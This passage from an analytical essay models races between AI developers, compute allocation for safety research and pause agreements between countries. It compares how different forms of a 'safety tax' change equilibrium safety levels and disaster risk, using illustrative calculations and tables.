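A rule that requires every lab to contribute would address free-riding directly. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25 percent, to safety research that they publish, or to donate that compute to safety nonprofits. Regulators would also rely on publication to enforce the rule. A company that secretly used this compute for capability research would have to share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. But companies may keep their best code and methods out of research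 they have to publish, which could make the research less relevant to their real systems.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers lets every new capability arrive on schedule. A plan that reduces customers' services over the takeoff period by 11.5 percent cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the less dangerous case. In the best plan, safety research gets the most compute relative to customers early on, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger still to come and customers lose less while the models are weaker.

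These figures are for a single regulated lab with no rivals. If racing labs offset a quarter of the gain, as they do in the race model, the 51 percent figure would rise to about 57 percent.

A lab can take compute for safety research from capability research or from customers. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but delays the benefits of a finished system. The better source depends on how much compute customers could use once capability research ends. In Gan's baseline, the lab should take compute only from customers if they would then receive more than about 64 percent of its compute. Otherwise, it should take some from capability research too.

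### A pause as time to learn

A delay can be most useful for safety research when capability stops advancing. During a pause, the danger from training stronger models stops. The danger from existing models continues, but it shrinks each month as safety knowledge grows. Every later model then starts with more safety knowledge.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it whose safety research is half as productive. If both pause at the start of the takeoff period and continue their safety work, the probability of a catastrophe in either country is:

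| Length of the joint pause | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| No pause | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

The leader could get most of the first year's benefit by pausing alone, since a 12-month pause leaves a risk of 29 percent. It can pause for twice its six-month lead because the follower initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and has fewer of these to draw on as the gap closes. After 12 months the follower overtakes the leader, so a longer pause needs an agreement.

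An agreement to pause becomes harder to keep as it goes on. Both countries' compute keeps growing, so a follower that secretly restarts would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond, and must pay for closer monitoring. With the payoffs Gan assumes, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring until month 19.

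If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, the risk after a 36-month pause falls from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Both countries then have more to gain from staying in the agreement, which extends the period when cooperation is possible to about month 25. This gain remains as long as checking the safety programme adds no more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

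The low risks in the table depend on the assumption that the first country to finish the takeoff period somehow ends the danger in both. If the follower also goes through the whole period, with its weaker safety research, a 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 79 percent instead of 7 percent. Safety knowledge that crosses the border then matters far more. After the leader's longest one-sided pause, the risk is 94 percent if the follower relies on its own research, and 47 percent if it also adopts half of what the leader learns. But Gan fixes the follower's speed in these simulations. If the follower responded to the extra safety as the racing labs do, it would go faster and lose part of the benefit.

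## One race calculated under each form of the tax

Besides the form of the tax, the published models differ in their assumptions about the number of teams, what those teams know and whose system can cause a disaster. Two models may therefore make different predictions for reasons unrelated to the tax. Calculating one simple race under each form of the tax, with everything else held fixed, isolates the tax's effect.

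Two teams know they have equal capability, and each chooses a safety level once. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The figures below are illustrations calculated from these assumptions, not published estimates of a real race.

### A condition that covers every form

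Suppose both teams have safety level s, and one considers giving up a percentage point of it. Let k be the percentage by which this improves its odds of winning. Starting from even odds, its chance of winning rises by k/4 percentage points, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth es. The price is one percentage point of safety in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the price balance when

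ks = 2/e.

Both teams take every precaution if k is no more than 2/e at full safety. At full enmity (e = 1), they do so if the last percentage point of safety lowers a team's odds by no more than 2 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, the limit is 4 percent.

A condition based on small changes can miss a large change that gives a higher payoff, as happens in some difference-form contests. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find equilibria in which some players randomise when luck has only a small effect on the outcome. Effort in that contest lowers a player's payoff whether the player wins or loses, whereas recklessness in the AI race lowers a team's payoff only when the team wins. This difference is enough to give the team's payoff a single peak under each of the continuous forms below, so the condition identifies the best choice.

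### Additive and proportional drag

With an additive drag in a difference-form contest, each percentage point of safety costs the same percentage of a team's odds, so k = mτ. The safety level is

s = min(1, 2/(emτ)),

the formula given earlier for the race of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

With a proportional drag in a ratio-form contest, k = mτ/(1 − τs). The cost rises with s, because each further loss comes out of a smaller remaining performance. The safety level is

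s = min(1, 2/[τ(2 + em)]).

At e = 1, m = 2 and τ = 0.8, the first formula gives full safety and no risk of disaster, while the second gives a safety level of 0.625 and a 37.5 percent risk.

It's tempting to conclude that a proportional tax is more dangerous than an additive one. But if both teams have capability 1, then c − τs and c(1 − τs) are the same formula. The whole gap comes from the contest. Calculating all four combinations, and then doubling both teams' capability, separates the two effects:

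| Tax | Contest | Risk, both capabilities 1 | Risk, both capabilities 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Difference | 0% | 0% |
| Additive | Ratio | 37.5% | 0% |
| Proportional | Difference | 0% | 37.5% |
| Proportional | Ratio | 37.5% | 37.5% |

As capability grows, an additive drag matters less in a ratio contest, which depends on relative performance, and a proportional drag matters more in a difference contest, which depends on absolute gaps. Risk is the same at both levels of capability only when an additive drag is paired with a difference contest or a proportional drag with a ratio contest. A modeller who uses either of the other pairings assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that general progress in AI by itself makes the race safer or more dangerous.

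Combining a proportional drag with a difference contest also explains the edge case Modeling Cooperation described, in which a safety insight raises total risk. Like the doubling of capability in the table, such an insight raises the performance both teams can reach at a given safety level.

### The same penalty with a different shape

The same values of m and τ don't describe equally heavy taxes in the two contests. At m = 2, τ = 0.8 and capability 1, moving from no safety to full safety divides a team's odds by about 5 in the difference contest and by 25 in the ratio contest. A fairer comparison gives both contests the same total penalty. The next table does this for bitter rivals, with m = 2 in the ratio contest:

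| Full safety divides a team's odds by | Risk, additive drag in a difference contest | Risk, proportional drag in a ratio contest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | 13% | 27% |
| 25 | 38% | 38% |
| 100 | 57% | 44% |

Most of the original gap between the two forms is gone. At a 25-fold penalty, they agree to within half a percentage point, although this is partly a coincidence.

The remaining difference is how the penalty is spread across levels of safety. With the 25-fold penalty, every ten percentage points of safety lower a team's odds by 28 percent in the difference contest. In the ratio contest, the first ten points lower them by 15 percent and the last ten by 49 percent. Teams in the ratio contest therefore give up their last points of safety even when the overall tax is light, but keep their first ones when it is heavy.

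A proportional tax also can't exceed 100 percent, so the risk in the ratio contest is never more than em/(2 + em), which is 50 percent at e = 1 and m = 2. An additive tax has no upper limit, and the risk approaches 100 percent as the tax grows.

Under the proportional drag, as under the subtracted tax of the earlier races, a lower τ brings more safety but no extra performance. At e = 1 and m = 2, teams below full safety always give up 1 unit of performance under the additive drag and 50 percent under the proportional drag.

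### When one team is stronger

When the teams differ, the form of the tax itself matters. Suppose two teams have capabilities 2 and 1 and compete in a ratio contest with m = 1. Without a tax, the stronger team wins with probability 2/3.

Full safety could cost each team 0.9 units of performance, or it could cost each team 60 percent. Either way, the two teams together lose 1.8 of their 3 units, but the burden falls differently:

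| | Subtract 0.9 from each | Take 60% from each |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger team's loss | 45% | 60% |
| Weaker team's loss | 90% | 60% |
| Stronger team's chance if both are fully safe | 92% | 67% |
| Stronger team's safety in equilibrium, e = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weaker team's safety in equilibrium, e = 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Disaster risk | 10% | 0% |

Under the additive tax, the weaker team would win only 8 percent of the time if it stayed fully safe. It therefore cuts its precautions by about a third, which raises its chance of winning to 28 percent. The stronger team is far enough ahead to stay fully safe, so all the danger comes from the weaker team.

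Safety work that takes the same number of engineers at every developer would act like the subtraction, because a small developer loses a larger share of its staff. Safety work that slows each training run by the same percentage would act like the proportional cut.

In a difference contest, by contrast, the subtraction leaves the odds unchanged and the percentage cut helps the weaker team. Whether safety rules favour large developers therefore also depends on the type of contest.

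### One budget for safety and performance

Now each team divides a fixed budget. It spends a share f on safety and the rest on performance, with

s = f^α and p = (1 − f)^β.

The contest has the ratio form. The same reasoning as before gives

f = 2α/(2α + emβ).

The share devoted to safety is always below 1 if the teams have any enmity and the contest depends at all on performance, because a team that put everything into safety would have no performance and would never win.

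At e = 1 and m = 2, the exponents lead to these outcomes:

| α | β | Share spent on safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 33% |

When both exponents are 1, performance is 1 − s, a proportional drag with a tax size of 1. When both are 0.5, the curve linking safety and performance is a quarter circle that bulges outwards, so a team can be fairly safe and fairly capable at once. This fits an earlier result by Trager and colleagues, cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that states choose more safety when the tradeoff is more concave.

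The share of the budget spent on safety is a poor measure of safety here. Teams in the last row spend 67 percent of their budget on safety but run a higher risk than teams in the second row, which spend 50 percent. An outside monitor who saw only these shares would wrongly rank the teams in the last row as safer.

Teams fall short of full safety because it is assumed to use up the entire budget. Suppose instead that it needs only a share φ (phi), so that s = (f/φ)^α until f reaches φ. Teams still prefer to spend the share given by the formula. If φ is no larger than that share, they spend only φ and are fully safe. With both exponents at 0.5, this happens when full safety needs half the budget or less.

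So with a budget, it matters most whether safety work is ever finished. Under the power laws of Jensen and colleagues it never is, because more compute always makes a system a little safer but never perfectly safe.

The simplified formula also leaves out budget size, since safety depends only on the share. This corresponds to the case θ = α/β in Jensen and colleagues' model, where cheaper compute has no effect. The formula therefore can't reproduce the finding of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that extra resources make AGI safer in small markets and more dangerous in large ones.

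### A later date or a slower pace

Waiting for safety and working more slowly sound like the same cost, but they lead to different forms of the tax.

Start with a delay. Suppose full safety takes D extra months, half of full safety takes half as long, and each month of head start multiplies a team's odds by exp[κ] (κ is kappa). Then k = κD, and the safety level is

s = min(1, 2/(eκD)).

This is the additive drag again, with κD in place of mτ.

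With Gan's fitted value of κ = 0.075 a month, two bitter rivals would accept a delay of up to 27 months for full safety. Gan's refit to a slower takeoff period of 36 months gives κ = 0.096, which lowers the limit to 21 months. In both cases the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that loses still keeps something. In the baseline, the prize is three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. For two labs that amounts to an enmity of 0.75, which raises the limit from 27 to 36 months.

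These limits look generous, since the nine months that OpenAI needed to align GPT-3 would be harmless by this calculation. A nine-month delay would reduce safety at full enmity only if κ exceeded 0.22, meaning that a one-year lead multiplied a team's odds by more than 14.

The limits depend on safety improving steadily until it is complete, however. In Tan's model the gains shrink instead, with s = 1 − exp[−λt] after t years. A team that waits for safety s then multiplies its odds by (1 − s)^(κ/λ). This is a proportional drag with a tax size of 1 and a decisiveness of κ/λ, and the safety level is

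s = 2λ/(2λ + eκ).

Rivals never reach full safety, because it would take forever. With Tan's λ of 0.2 a year and Gan's κ of 0.9 a year, bitter rivals launch after 1.8 years at a 69 percent risk. If safety research goes twice as fast, they launch after 1.6 years at a 53 percent risk. The risk would have been 48 percent if they had kept to the original date, so launching earlier loses about a quarter of the possible reduction in risk. In Tan's own model, the whole reduction disappears because the first to launch wins, however small its lead.

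A slower pace works differently. Suppose discovery is a matter of luck, as in Loury's memoryless race, and safety lowers a team's arrival rate from h to h(1 − τs). This is a proportional drag in a ratio contest with m = 1, so

s = min(1, 2/[τ(2 + e)]).

If a team without precautions is v times as fast as a fully safe one, τ is 1 − 1/v. Both teams are fully safe whenever v is at most 1 + 2/e, which is 3 for bitter rivals. The standard value in Han and colleagues' model is 1.5, well below that limit. Even if full precautions almost halt a team's work, bitter rivals keep a safety level of about 0.67, whereas a long enough delay in the steady-learning version drives safety towards zero.

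A slower team can still win the memoryless race by luck, which limits the penalty for being slow. If development instead takes a fixed number of steps and the faster team always finishes first, decisiveness is infinite. In that case, equal teams drop all their precautions at any v above 1 if they can adjust their safety gradually.

### Any level of safety or all or nothing

The forms above let a team choose any safety level. Roussel and colleagues allow only two choices, pausing or racing, because they think governments decide that way. The game in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also has only two moves, one safe and one unsafe.

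Take the additive drag in a difference contest, with e = 1 and mτ = 3. Teams that can choose any level settle at s = 2/3, a risk of 33 percent. Now let them choose only between full safety and a safety level of 0.5. A team's expected payoff is:

| | Rival fully safe | Rival at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team fully safe | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Team at 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

There are now two equilibria, one with no risk and one with a risk of 50 percent. Full safety is stable because the only available cut in safety is too large to be worthwhile. It would raise the team's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, but half of those wins would end in disaster. If the team could cut its safety only to 0.9, it would, because its payoff would be 0.52.

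Which equilibrium occurs depends on how likely each team thinks its rival is to be safe. A team does better by being fully safe if it puts that probability above 43 percent.

The unsafe equilibrium appears once mτ reaches 2 ln 3, or about 2.2. At that point, a team with a safety level of 0.5 beats a fully safe team three times in four. If only one team switched to full safety, it would therefore get 0.25, no more than it already gets. Roussel and colleagues' threshold formula gives the same value if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as losing.

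How many equilibria there are depends heavily on how unsafe the unsafe option is:

| Safety of the unsafe option | Both fully safe is stable if | Both unsafe is stable if |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | mτ has any value | mτ is at least 2.20 |
| 0.7 | mτ is at most 3.05 | mτ is at least 2.06 |
| 0.85 | mτ is at most 2.38 | mτ is at least 2.02 |

As the shortcut gets smaller, the range with two equilibria narrows toward 2, where teams with a free choice begin to leave full safety. With the unsafe option at 0.85, the level Roussel and colleagues use, a joint pause is not stable at mτ = 3, and both teams race at a 15 percent risk. Their paper finds that a pause is stable under more conditions because it allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing, which lowers effective enmity.

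Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option in later work, in which a state keeps developing but puts more effort into safety. They expect this to be rational in a narrow range of circumstances. In the present race, a middle option can undermine an agreement to pause, even though it looks safer than racing. If teams may choose safety levels of 0.5, 0.75 or 1 at mτ = 3, a team facing a fully safe rival prefers 0.75, so the equilibrium without risk disappears. The two remaining equilibria carry risks of 25 and 50 percent.

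Making the shortcut safer can have the same effect. If researchers raise its safety level above 0.5 while its advantage in the race stays fixed, full safety is no longer stable once the level passes 0.61. Two teams that were pausing together would go from no risk to a risk of about 39 percent, which then falls as the shortcut gets safer. The reversal that Stafford and colleagues found can therefore occur with just a limited set of options, without their stages of knowledge or repeated attempts.

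Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can choose any speed and may still end up either racing or pacing, so two stable outcomes don't prove that the choice is all or nothing.

### The thresholds side by side

The next table gives the heaviest tax at which both teams are certain to choose full safety, and the highest risk in any equilibrium if the tax keeps growing. The ratio contest and the budget both use m = 2. The budget also has both exponents at 0.5, and the delay with steady learning uses κ = 0.075 a month.

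| Form of the tax | Full safety if | Limit, e = 1 | Limit, e = 0.5 | Highest risk, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive drag, difference contest | mτ ≤ 2/e | 2 | 4 | Approaches 100% |
| Proportional drag, ratio contest | τ ≤ 2/(2 + em) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Lower arrival rate | v ≤ 1 + 2/e | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| Delay, steady learning | D ≤ 2/(eκ) | 27 months | 53 months | Approaches 100% |
| Delay, diminishing returns | Never | – | – | Approaches 100% |
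| Budget that full safety would use up | Never | – | – | 29% |
| Choice of 0.5 or 1, difference contest | mτ < 2 ln(1 + 2/e) | 2.2 | 3.2 | 50% |

In every row, lowering enmity, decisiveness, or both teams' tax never makes the race more dangerous, whatever unit the tax is measured in. A smaller tax means a smaller φ for a budget and a higher λ for a delay with diminishing returns. When teams can choose any safety level, enmity and decisiveness appear only as a product (em, or eκ for a delay), so halving one has the same effect as halving the other.

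Adding teams increases the danger in all the continuous forms, but the increase is bounded. For n equal teams, the condition becomes ks = n/[(n − 1)e]. The right-hand side falls from 2/e with two teams to 1.5/e with three, and it never falls below 1/e. Under an additive drag, a race with any larger number of teams therefore has at least half the safety of a two-team race.

Other conclusions depend on the form of the tax. A light tax is harmless under an additive or proportional drag, but not if safety work has no end. Halving decisiveness lowers risk as much as halving the tax under an additive drag, but less under a proportional drag in a ratio contest. In the latter case, with e = 1, m = 2 and τ = 1, the risk is 50 percent. Halving the tax reduces it to zero, while halving decisiveness reduces it to 33 percent.

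The form of the tax also affects whether teams would keep a joint promise of full safety without outside enforcement. With mτ = 3, teams that can make small adjustments would each gain by breaking the promise slightly, so it needs enforcement. If the only alternative to full safety is a safety level of 0.5, each team keeps the promise as long as it expects the other to.
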